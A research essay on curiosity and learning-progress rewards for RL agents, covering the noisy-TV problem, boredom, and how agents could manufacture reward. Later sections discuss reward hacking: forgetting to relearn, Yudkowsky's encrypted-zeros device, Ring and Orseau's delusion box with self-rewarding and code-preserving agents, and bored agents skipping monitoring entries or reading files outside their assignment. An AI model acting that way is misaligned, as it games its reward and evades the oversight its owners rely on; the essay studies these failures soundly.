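$$r = g(o,a) - \ln \mathrm{MSE}\big(o', f(o,a)\big)$$

Suppose the agent opens a door. The error model estimates that the previous dynamics model would have had a squared error of 8, and the current model's squared error is 4, so the reward is ln 8 − ln 4 ≈ 0.69. In front of the television, both errors are about 9, so the reward is about zero. An agent with LPM would therefore choose the door, while an agent rewarded for prediction error would choose the television because the current model's error is larger there.

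Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which error falls. A drop in error from 0.08 to 0.04 also gives a reward of 0.69. An activity can therefore continue to produce large rewards after the agent has nearly mastered it, as long as the error keeps halving.

The error model also handles the problem of the noisy room and the quiet corridor. Its estimate depends on the situation, so an agent that walks into a corridor it knows to be quiet gets no reward for the drop in error. This works only if the estimate is accurate. In the maze experiment below, the queue held only the last 100 errors, so the estimate for a place the agent had not visited recently could be out of date, which could make the reward wrong too.

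### How is the reward related to information gain?

Hou and colleagues prove a link between their reward and information gain, meaning how far the data $D$ shift the agent's beliefs about the right model parameters $\theta$:

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\,D_{KL}\big[p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the amount of data. With 100 observations, $c$ is 50, so an information gain of 5 guarantees a reward of at least 0.1. They also prove that the reward is zero if the agent has gained no information and, under a further condition, only in that case.

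The proof assumes that observations are independent and have Gaussian noise, and that the parameters affect the probability of the data only through the mean squared error. It also assumes that the updated model fits the data at least as well as the agent's revised beliefs do on average. Hou and colleagues say that non-Gaussian noise is difficult to analyse, and a television showing random photographs would produce such noise.

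The paper describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that because it sets a minimum for the reward and no maximum. If $c$ is 1 and two activities bring information gains of 1 and 2, the theorem allows rewards of 5 and 2, and the agent would then prefer the less informative activity. The theorem also averages over all the models the agent considered possible before it saw the data, while the error model averages the recent errors of a single earlier model. So the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

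### Where the method wins and loses

The simplest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward was similar for both and fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Another method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave different rewards for the two in the meantime. A third method, which rewards observations that are unlike earlier ones, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout the experiment.

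Hou and colleagues then tested agents in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 positions, using curiosity as the only reward. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. LPM agents visited an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any rival. Without noise, the similarity-based rival did best, with 1,276 positions. LPM's average over all three versions was 1,348, which implies about 1,269 without noise, only slightly fewer than that rival. Oddly, LPM agents explored more with noise than without it. With only ten runs per version, some of these differences may be due to chance.

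In the Atari experiments, agents also received the game's score as a reward. Each of the three games had a normal version and a noisy one, in which standing idle replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM scored best in four of the six versions. Noise reduced its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and made almost no difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method that scored best on the normal *Space Invaders* scored zero on the noisy version. In another test, agents had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. LPM did about as well as a prediction-error method, and both did much better than the other methods.

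### Why a simpler measure of progress can fail

Some rewards for improvement do not resist noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) used a grid of 900 cells, each displaying a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same pattern, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

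| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random-network error, using the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random-network error, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there, which is an example of the noisy-TV problem. But the agent rewarded for improvement also did worse than one that moved at random.

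That agent's reward was the error on an observation before training on it, minus the error on the same observation afterwards. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its poor result to the unreliability of a single sample. The reward also has a more basic problem, which a single pixel is enough to show. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the pixel turns out to be 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way to 1, which is 0.55. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the reward is 0.05. If the pixel is always 1, the error and the reward both shrink towards zero as the model learns. If the pixel is randomly 0 or 1 with equal chance, the error averages 0.5 at every visit, so the reward averages 0.05 forever. The agent keeps being rewarded for fitting the observation it has just seen, even though this doesn't help the model predict the next one.

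Learning progress has to be measured on new examples of the same kind of input. LPM does this by calculating the current model's error on each observation before training on it. Bhaskara and Wang did not include LPM in their comparison. Their own method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain when learning is finished, and subtracts this from the current error. Like disagreement between models, this rewards what the agent still has to learn, but it needs only one model of the world. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

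Blad and colleagues measure learning progress from changes in the model's parameters. The reward is high when an observation pushes parameters that have been moving in a consistent direction. Random observations push in inconsistent directions, which mostly cancel out. Agents with this reward could still solve the six-room task that the prediction-error agents could not. In a separate test with four sets of pictures, some with random labels, the method neither favoured nor avoided noise and spent almost equal time on each set, whereas a prediction-error method strongly favoured the noisiest.

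Rewards other than learning progress can also keep an agent from being distracted by the television. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses a reward based on how observations are related in time, and reports that its agent visited every position in a large grid that included a noisy region.

### Learnable but useless

These methods are meant to stop agents from wasting time on what they can't learn, but they don't stop agents from learning things they have no use for. A warehouse robot could spend months learning which serial number is on which box. Its predictions would really improve, so it would be rewarded for learning progress without moving any parcels.

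In one experiment, Blad and colleagues gave each picture an arbitrary label that never changed, so a particular cat might always be labelled "dog". A model can learn such labels only by memorising them, and it receives reward for this as it would for any other learning. The researchers accept that their reward can't separate learning that helps with a task from learning that doesn't, and they attribute this to learning progress itself rather than to how they measure it.

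An agent eventually learns all it can from any single distractor of this kind, but it may never run out of new ones. If there are always more of Schmidhuber's red boxes, each with a new pattern to learn, the agent never has a reason to do anything else. It might even find a way to make new distractors itself.

Some rewards also favour learning slowly. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that is uncertain about four coin tosses, which leaves 16 equally likely possibilities. It can see all four results at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Suppose its reward is the total change in its probabilities. If it sees all four at once, one probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall to zero, for a total change of 1.875. Each result it sees separately doubles the probability of half the remaining possibilities and reduces the rest to zero, for a total change of 1. Seeing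 three results one at a time therefore earns 3, so the agent prefers that option even though it learns less. A reward for information gain avoids this, because it gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second.

### When does the agent leave its task?

Suppose a robot's task gives a reward of 1 per step, and its designer has given learning progress a weight of 0.5. The robot would make progress of 3 in its first step on a nearby distractor, such as a shelf of boxes with serial numbers. The reward for that step would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, more than the task gives, so the robot leaves its task.

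As the robot masters the distractor, its progress falls. The table shows what each step there is worth under three different weights.

| Step at the distractor | Progress | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

With a weight of 1, the robot leaves its task for four steps before returning. With a weight of 0.5 it leaves for two, and with a weight of 0.3 it never leaves. It leaves whenever its progress is greater than the task's reward divided by the weight. When the weight is 0.5, that threshold is 2.

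Losing two steps hardly matters, but if a new distractor is always within reach, the robot can take the first and most rewarding step with each one and then move on. It earns 1.5 per step indefinitely, compared with 1 for working, so it never returns to its task. Mastery doesn't prevent this, and only a weight below one third would keep the robot working.

Whether static distracts the robot depends on the kind of curiosity reward. If the robot were rewarded for prediction error and the television always produced an error of 3, the robot would receive 1.5 per step for as long as it watched. If it were rewarded for learning progress, watching would bring no reward on average, and the robot would keep working.

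A low weight is not always enough, because many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds. Suppose the robot gets a single point for finding an exit 100 steps away, an average of 0.01 per step. Even with a weight of 0.01, the distractor's first step is worth 0.03, three times as much. Burda and colleagues used this weight, without tuning it, in five Atari games with rare rewards, and curiosity improved the score in four of them. But the best weight varies, and *Hyper*, a paper on making exploration less sensitive to such settings, says that curiosity methods need extensive tuning for each environment.

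Designers can also reduce the weight during training, as Blad and colleagues suggest. If the weight falls steadily from 0.5 to zero, it drops below one third a third of the way through training. After that, it is never worth leaving the task for the distractor in the table, and the robot has the remaining two thirds of training to unlearn any tendency to visit it.

### What this predicts after deployment

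The calculation applies to a deployed robot only if the robot still receives the curiosity reward or has acquired a drive. If its owner keeps training it with that reward, the calculation applies in full, and the owner can fix the problem by lowering the reward's weight.

If training left the robot with a drive for learning progress, it should still leave its task for new things it can learn, even after the owner removes the reward and freezes its weights. Lowering the curiosity weight would no longer have an effect, because the robot's network would determine how much work it gives up to learn. That rate may differ from the 0.5 used in training, so the owner would have to measure it, for example by offering distractors alongside tasks of different importance.

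If neither the reward nor a drive remains, we have no reason to expect the robot to abandon its work to learn. It might still go to the shelf of boxes out of habit, but in that case it would ignore a shelf elsewhere that offered just as much to learn.

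## Does such an agent get bored, and what does it do then?

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets bored in the functional sense that it is drawn away from activities that no longer yield progress, either because it has mastered them or because it can't get better at them. Those activities stop earning reward, so any that still offer progress become more attractive.

Human boredom is also unpleasant, and a reward of zero isn't obviously so. On the comparative theories of valence, zero reward feels bad until the expectation of progress adapts, but many people find a dull job worse as the hours go by.

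### What bores people

In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave people two buttons. One always brought up the same picture of an everyday object, and the other brought up a random picture from a set of 449. Another version used recordings of spoken words. The choice had no other consequences. Within a few dozen clicks, people were choosing the varied button about 80% of the time. Even so, their average rating of how bored they felt rose from 35% before the session to 91% after it.

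People who reported more boredom avoided the monotonous button more, though the correlation was modest (0.32 among 53 people). They rated the task as unpleasant and unexciting, similar to their ratings of imagined boredom, but rated imagined curiosity as pleasant and exciting. Seiler and colleagues suggest that boredom pushes people away from a situation without directing them anywhere, while curiosity draws them towards something in particular.

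In a further experiment, 148 people chose between sets of different sizes. They avoided the smaller set more strongly when the choice was between 8 pictures and 1 than when it was between 64 and 8. The entropy (average information) of a random pick is 0 bits from 1 picture, 3 bits from 8 and 6 bits from 64, so in the long run the difference is 3 bits in both cases. But people had only 100 clicks per round, which limited how much of that information they experienced. Someone who has seen 16 different pictures once each, for example, has experienced only 4 bits. When the researchers calculated the entropy of the pictures each person had seen so far, the same curve described choices in both cases.

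The varied button offered entropy but no learning progress, because nobody could learn to predict the next picture. It worked much like a noisy television, and people still preferred it. In the monster game that Ten and colleagues used, by contrast, players without a goal chose the unlearnable family slightly less often than chance. Those players could turn to learnable families, while the only alternative for Seiler's participants was monotony. Human boredom therefore seems to respond to a lack of information as well as to a lack of progress.

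Whether people choose effort over doing nothing also depends on what else they could be doing. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, let students choose between doing nothing for ten seconds and adding 1 or 3 to each of four digits in their heads. They analysed 49 students online and 51 in a bare laboratory room without their phones. The odds of choosing the harder option were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory. Students there preferred adding 3 to doing nothing, while those online preferred doing nothing, perhaps because people at home can do other things during the ten seconds. The room may not explain the whole difference, because the students knew which version they were signing up for and the experimenter's presence may have encouraged effort.

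The available alternatives changed which tasks students chose but not how accurately they did them. Embrey and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that people put less effort into a task when they have a better option.

### Building an agent that gets bored

Schmidhuber's early designs already included boredom. His *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) describes an agent rewarded for prediction error, which gets bored with what it can already predict but never with static. The companion paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), rewards the agent for improving its predictions, so it should get bored with both. Neither design needs a separate mechanism for boredom, because an agent that learns to seek a reward will also learn to leave when the reward stops.

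Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, gave boredom a mechanism of its own. Their comparison is with a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog gets better at guessing where the ball will go, and the child has to keep inventing new throws to keep the dog interested. The agent plays both parts:

1. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. It knows which throw is coming.
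2. A second model, the meta-model, predicts the next state from the current state alone. Like the dog, it has to guess from the agent's habits.
3. The agent measures the gap between the two predictions. A large gap means that its action led to something the meta-model didn't expect.
4. The meta-model trains to reduce the gap. Yu and colleagues call this devaluation, and identify it with boredom, because familiar outcomes come to count for less.
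5. The reward is the amount by which the gap shrinks, and the agent learns to choose actions that bring more of it.

Suppose the dog starts by giving each of four directions a probability of 25%, and the child keeps throwing to the left. If the dog raises its probability for the left to 50%, the gap falls from 2 bits to 1, and the reward is 1. Raising it from 50% to 80% gives a reward of 0.68, and going from 80% to 90% gives only 0.17. A throw to the right would now produce a gap of 4.9 bits, which leaves much more room for improvement. The agent therefore gains more from changing the throw as the dog gets better at predicting the old one.

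Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated landscape where some places pulled the agent in and others pushed it away. Each agent explored for 30,000 steps, and its forward model then trained for another 30,000 on the data it had collected. The table shows the forward model's average error over 128 runs.

| Source of the agent's reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Improvement of the meta-model (boredom) | 1.24% |
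| Improvement of the forward model (learning progress) | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the boredom agent's record | 1.30% |
| Random numbers | 1.63% |
| No reward, random actions | 22.15% |

The boredom agent did best, but an agent with an ordinary reward for learning progress did almost as well. An agent that received copied rewards, regardless of its own actions, performed about as well as the learning-progress agent. Even random rewards removed most of the error, apparently because an agent that acted entirely at random stayed trapped in the place that pulled it in. The experiment shows that leaving familiar places helps, but gives little reason to think an agent needs a special mechanism for boredom. The landscape also contained no randomness, so the experiment did not test boredom with static.

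### When is it time to quit?

An agent can measure learning progress only after learning, but to decide whether to quit, it needs to estimate how much progress is still to come. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Their answer resembles affective inference theory in that something is interesting because of the progress the agent can still expect.

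They represent everything the agent knows, together with a new object, as one string of bits. With more computing effort, the agent can sometimes find a much shorter description of the string, which counts as a breakthrough. If the last breakthrough came at level $\hat m$ and the search has now reached level $t$, the stagnation length is $t-\hat m$. They prove that the chance of any further breakthrough is

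$$p = 2^{-(t-\hat m)+O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the length of the string. Without the last term, a stagnation length of 10 would leave a chance of about one in a thousand, and 20 would leave one in a million. But that term can matter. For a string of 1,000 bits, the logarithm is about 10, so the term could change the chance by a factor of a thousand or more. The result is informative only when the stagnation is long compared with that logarithm.

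The levels count bits of complexity, not hours. They convert to running time through the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a related version that counts the states of a simple machine, the values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. One more unit of stagnation can therefore mean an enormous wait, and the theorem doesn't give a fixed time, such as a week, after which an agent should give up.

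The result also depends on a prior, which is an assumption about what kinds of data the world contains:

- The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely. A further breakthrough, if there is one, saves only about 2 bits on average.
- The algorithmic prior favours strings that a short program can produce. If the best description so far is 100 bits above the level the search has reached, a further breakthrough saves about 50 bits. It is also more likely than under the length prior, so the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large.
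- The speed prior favours strings that a short program can produce quickly. It makes a further breakthrough almost impossible, because a good description would probably have turned up already.

Under the first two priors, the time since the last breakthrough matters most. The size of that breakthrough and the number of earlier ones hardly matter. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner designed a robot that instead goes wherever its error has fallen the most.

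To see whether the pattern holds for realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every short program in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. About 120 million were 2-Tag programs, which repeatedly delete letters from the front of a word and add others at the end. Another 34 million used Rule 110, in which each cell in a row switches on or off depending on itself and its two neighbours. The other 2.3 billion were written with seven of the eight instructions in the programming language Brainfuck. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the number of steps since the last breakthrough grew. The speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in the theory. These tests are more relevant to a real agent than the theorem is, because they use actual computing steps, but the data came from tiny programs rather than experiments,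 conversations or scientific problems.

### The cost of quitting on a plateau

Some problems bring no progress for a long time and then a lot of it. Suppose an agent can make 1 bit of progress per step on easy puzzles, while a hard problem brings none for 500 steps and then 2,000 bits at once, an average of 4 per step. An agent that quits after 50 steps without progress will never solve the hard problem, and will make less progress overall than it could have.

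Quitting may still be the right policy if such problems are rare. If only one hard problem in a hundred has a solution, the agent would take 50,000 steps to gain 2,000 bits, or 0.04 per step, and should stick to the puzzles. But if that one solution is a cure for a disease, the agent's owner may think it worth 50,000 steps. So an agent can abandon a problem too early because it mispredicts its reward, or because the reward leaves out most of what the owner cares about. Better forecasting would help only with the first problem.

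Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that late breakthroughs happen and may be more common in some fields. They expect a long history of discoveries to be a better guide to subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles. They also suggest that an experienced agent could learn different expectations for different kinds of problem, and so persist longer with a mathematical proof than with data it knows to be mostly noise.

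### Learning faster but staying dissatisfied

A designer can also make dull places unpleasant, in the functional sense, by comparing each reward with a standard. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did this with agents that search a grid for food. The agents learned from the reward

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

where $r$ is the reward for food, $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The estimate adapts to experience, but in most of the experiments the aspiration level stays fixed. The table gives the average amount of food reward that agents collected in a small grid when they learned from different parts of the formula.

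| Environment | Food only | Adapting expectation | Aspiration level | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random place after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Most of the benefit came from the aspiration level. Suppose it is 0.95 and the agent stands on an empty square. The agent receives a reward of −0.95, lowers its estimate for that square, and moves to one it hasn't tried, where its estimate is still zero. An agent rewarded only for food has no reason to prefer the untried square until it has found some food. The aspiration level pushes the agent away from dull places without directing it anywhere in particular, as Seiler and colleagues say boredom does for people. Adapting expectations helped mainly when the food moved, because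 the agent gave up sooner on a place that no longer had food.

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward $f$ as a simple stand-in for happiness, and find that the agents that collected the most food were often moderately unhappy. But comparison doesn't always lead to dissatisfaction. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 gets +0.1 for every step at the food, where the reward is 1, and could stay there contentedly. Dissatisfaction lasts when the standard keeps rising. In a task with ten slot machines whose payouts kept changing, the best agent raised its aspirations at every step. It collected 34,609 in payouts, compared with 32,220 for an agent without aspirations, but its $f$ kept falling. With ten machines that paid nearly the same, comparison made agents less happy without improving their results.

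The push can also go wrong. In a larger grid, reaching the food sent the agent back to its starting point. An agent with a fixed aspiration level visited the start so often, and lowered its estimate of the start's value so far, that it began taking needlessly long routes to the food. Similarly, a warehouse robot might put off finishing an interesting job because a dull one comes next.

### Neglecting dull work

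Researchers have observed functional boredom in simulated agents while the curiosity reward is active. For example, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's robot moved on from sounds whose effect it could predict. But there seems to be no published experiment in which a trained agent neglected useful work out of boredom. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents that could reset their own simulated needs solved a task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that option, but they were tampering with their needs rather than escaping monotony. The rest of this section is therefore inference and, like the predictions about distraction, assumes an active curiosity reward or a lasting drive.

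Monitoring is the work a bored agent is most likely to abandon. Suppose an agent checks one log entry per step, earns 50 points for each fault it finds, and finds one in every 1,000 entries. It soon predicts almost every entry, so its learning progress is close to zero, and it earns an average of 0.05 points per step. If learning progress has a weight of 0.1, the agent gains by leaving for anything that offers progress above 0.5 per step. If the task earned 1 point per step, that threshold would be 10. The designer could plant an artificial fault in every 100 entries, which would raise the average reward to 0.55 and the threshold to 5.5.

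An agent with an aspiration level might stop work even with nothing better to do. If the designer subtracts 0.2 from every reward, each entry is worth −0.15 instead of 0.05. An agent that can end its shift and receive zero from then on will do so immediately, though it would have kept working without the subtraction. A rule for quitting after long stagnation could have the same effect. If the agent treats faults as the only sign of progress and gives up after 200 entries without a fault, it will leave about 82% of its shifts before finding one.

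The agent might also keep working and look for novelty in the job itself, by reading files outside its assignment, trying unfamiliar tools, or replacing a reliable procedure with an untested one. These actions could do harm even if the agent still checked every entry.

If boredom affects agents as it affected the students doing arithmetic, they will skip some entries but check the rest as accurately as ever, so an owner should count skipped entries as well as errors. An agent might also skip entries because it has learned that nobody notices. To tell whether boredom is the cause, the owner could give it two logs with the same rate of faults and the same reward for finding them, one repetitive and one full of patterns it has yet to learn. A bored agent should neglect the repetitive log, while one that is only avoiding effort should neglect both.

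## Can an agent manufacture its own learning progress?

An agent that has run out of things to learn can look for more or create some. Suppose a household robot is rewarded for learning progress and already knows the house thoroughly. It could let itself forget the kitchen and then relearn it. It could shuffle the contents of a drawer with its camera off and then find out where everything went. Or it could change the record of its old errors so that its present ones look like an improvement. Shuffling the drawer is the hardest case for a designer to rule out, because there the robot really does learn something.

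### Forgetting in order to relearn

Suppose the designer tests the robot's model on the same fixed set of questions after every step and rewards it by the drop in error. If $E_t$ is the error after step $t$, the rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(E_{t-1}-E_t)=E_0-E_T$$

Every error between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). A robot whose error goes from 2 to 6 and back to 2 receives −4 and then +4, so it gains nothing by forgetting.

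The cancellation works only if the reward fully penalizes the robot for getting worse. A designer might prefer to ignore losses, or to reward absolute progress as Chartouny and colleagues recommend, to avoid driving the robot away from skills it has lost. Either choice lets the robot gain reward by forgetting a skill and relearning it. The last column of the table gives the value of repeating this cycle forever, with a discount of 0.9 per step.

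| Rule | Error rises from 2 to 6 | Error falls from 6 to 2 | One cycle | Endless cycles, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −4 | +4 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Losses ignored | 0 | +4 | 4 | 18.9 |
| Absolute progress | +4 | +4 | 8 | 40 |

Discounting makes the signed rule safer. Without it, the robot has no reason to prefer staying put to going round in circles, since both earn zero. With it, the penalty for forgetting comes first and counts for more than the refund. The discounted total is

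$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}(E_{t-1}-E_t)=E_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}E_t$$

The last term is a weighted average of all the robot's future errors, so the robot does best by reducing its error early and keeping it low. Under the other two rules, discounting reduces the gain from forgetting but doesn't eliminate it.

Those two rules also reward chance. If slight noise in the test makes the measured error vary between 2.9 and 3.1, the robot gets a reward of 0.2 each time the error falls from 3.1 to 2.9, without learning or forgetting anything.

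Few agents can forget at will, but some could act in ways that make them forget. Training a neural network on one skill often overwrites others, so the robot could forget what it learned in the kitchen by spending a week in the garage. An agent that keeps its knowledge in a file could delete the file.

Information gain can go wrong in a similar way. The usual formula measures how far a new belief is from the old one, so the reward is never negative, even when new evidence returns the agent to its original belief. If an agent raises its belief that a parcel is in the van from 50% to 90% and then returns to 50%, it earns 0.53 bits for the first change and 0.74 for the second, though it is as uncertain as when it started. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) simulated a learner that saw 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of its one-step gains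 rose throughout, while the distance between its current and original beliefs went up and down.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the one-step gains add up correctly on average when an agent plans ahead, so an agent can't expect to profit from changing its mind. But their proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, which don't allow for forgetting. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a formula that is safer when an agent can forget, the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. In the parcel example, entropy goes from 1 bit to 0.47 and back to 1, so the rewards are +0.53 and −0.53. These rewards telescope, so an agent that wiped its memory would lose as much as it could later regain.

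### A test that grows with experience

Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress has no fixed test. It compares the old and new models on everything the agent has stored so far, and the store keeps growing. If $C(m,h)$ is the number of bits that model $m$ needs for history $h$, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[C(m_{t-1},h_t)-C(m_t,h_t)\big]=C(m_0,h_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\underbrace{\big[C(m_{t-1},h_t)-C(m_{t-1},h_{t-1})\big]}_{\text{cost of new data on arrival}}-C(m_T,h_T)$$

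While no new data arrive, the middle term is zero, so the agent gains nothing by forgetting, just as with a fixed test. It loses every bit it can no longer save and gets the same bits back when it relearns.

The robot can exploit a small loophole by forgetting a model and relearning it after collecting new data. Suppose it has stored 1,000 observations of the kitchen, each of which takes 2 bits with its model of the kitchen and 8 bits without. By forgetting the model, the robot loses 6,000 bits of reward. It then records another 500 observations at 8 bits each. When it relearns the kitchen, it saves 6 bits on each of the 1,500 observations and gains 9,000 bits of reward, for a net gain of 3,000. Had it kept the model, the new observations would have brought no progress. Discounting largely closes this loophole because the loss comes before the gain. If the robot records one observation per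 step and discounts by 1% per step, forgetting yields a net gain only while the history holds fewer than about 100 observations of the kitchen.

Another strategy would yield much more under the formula. The total is large when data need a long description on arrival but only a short one at the end, and an agent may be able to make such data.

### A million encrypted zeros

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should aim to keep improving its compression of what it observes. He expected this aim to lead the AI to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied from the audience that the AI could satisfy the aim far better by building a device that encrypts a regular string of bits and then reveals the key.

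With a million zeros and a 256-bit key, the device would work like this:

1. The device picks a random key, which the agent doesn't know.
2. It encrypts a million zeros with the key and shows the agent the result. The string looks random, so the agent needs a million bits to store it.
3. It reveals the key.
4. The agent can now describe the string as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". If it already has the encryption program, this takes 256 bits for the key and about 40 for the rest.
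5. The agent receives a reward of about 999,700 bits, and the device picks a new key.

Schmidhuber's red box of 1,000 dots gave 860 bits of reward, so one use of the device gives more than a thousand times as much. Describing a billion zeros would take the same key and about ten more bits, so the agent can increase the reward while adding almost nothing to the description.

Comparing the models on the full history doesn't prevent this. The history includes the million bits, which the old model stores in full and the new model encodes in about 300 bits. The agent has become better at describing what it has seen, which is what Schmidhuber meant to reward. It has not moved to easier data or relearned something it once knew.

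A more recent account of interestingness has the same difficulty. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish three cases in which an agent meets a new object. The object may look random to the agent, contain a pattern of its own, or allow a shorter description of what the agent already has. They consider the third case the most interesting. The revealed key is an example, because the encrypted string is already in the agent's memory when the key arrives.

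Discounting doesn't reliably limit the reward either. If the device doubles the length of the string at every step and the discount is 0.9, each reward counts about 1.8 times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. Sun and colleagues make a similar point with an ever-growing list of slot machines, and conclude that the value of curiosity is well defined only if the environment's information, or its growth rate, is bounded. In practice, the agent's memory would limit how much information it could gain.

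A robot can also manufacture learning progress without cryptography by shuffling the drawer, since each shuffle creates a new arrangement that it can learn over the next few looks. This yields much smaller rewards than the cryptographic method but takes much less effort.

### Does it help to count running time?

Looks (2010) gives a related example, credited to Steve Rayhawk, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. An agent records 2,000 bits from a generator with a 1,000-bit seed and can't compress them. It then looks up the seed, which lets it describe the same string in a little over 1,000 bits. It has made nearly 1,000 bits of progress, but most people would find it very dull.

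Looks adds that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts bits. *Driven by Compression Progress* offers one method that counts only the length of a description and another that also counts running time, treating halving the time as equivalent to shortening the description by one bit.

If only description length counts, Yudkowsky's device produces almost no learning progress. Before the agent learns the key, it could store a few hundred bits of the encrypted string and a short program that tries every key until one reproduces those bits. That description is about as short as one that contains the key.

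If running time also counts, trying all $2^{256}$ keys adds about 264 bits to the earlier description. Looks estimates that learning a seed then saves only about the logarithm of its length, which would be 8 bits for this key. He seems to leave out the stretch of string that the agent must store to recognise the right key. Including it would raise the saving to roughly 250 bits, which is still tiny compared with 999,700.

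A real agent could not run the search, so it would have to treat the string as random until the key arrived, and it would still record the full million bits of progress. Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power, which are the ones the device can reward.

Looks therefore suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data. Progress on books or human faces would count, but progress on the encrypted string would not. He admits this is less elegant. It also requires the designer to decide in advance what matters, and an agent might respond by making trivial puzzles out of faces.

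The device is weaker evidence about human pleasure than it may seem. Few people would enjoy watching it, but a person couldn't decrypt a million bits by hand and so would make no compression progress. On the comparative theories of valence, even a machine that could decrypt them would feel neutral once it came to expect the progress, though the reward would still give it a full incentive to continue.

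### Agents that control what they see

Instead of arranging the world to get a reward, an agent might interfere with the signals that determine it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent writes for it. The program can pass the agent's observations through unchanged or replace them with something else. They consider how four idealised agents would use it:

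- A reinforcement learner, whose reward is part of what it observes, sets the reward to its maximum of 1. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists.
- A goal seeker shows itself observations in which it has achieved its goal.
- A prediction seeker, which wants its predictions to be right, replaces the world with a sequence it can predict.
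- A knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It avoids constant use of the box, because the box would hide the world it wants to learn about.

The prediction seeker resembles an agent rewarded for low error, and the knowledge seeker is closer to one rewarded for learning progress. The first three agents also become preoccupied with survival if the world can rewrite their code. A reinforcement learner whose code is intact can give itself full reward forever, so in a simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged.

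Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments that are mostly not full proofs. Their agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to discover the box. In the argument about the knowledge seeker, the agent knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau says that knowledge should be hard to fake. An agent can't put new knowledge into the world, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thinks knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial aim with this property.

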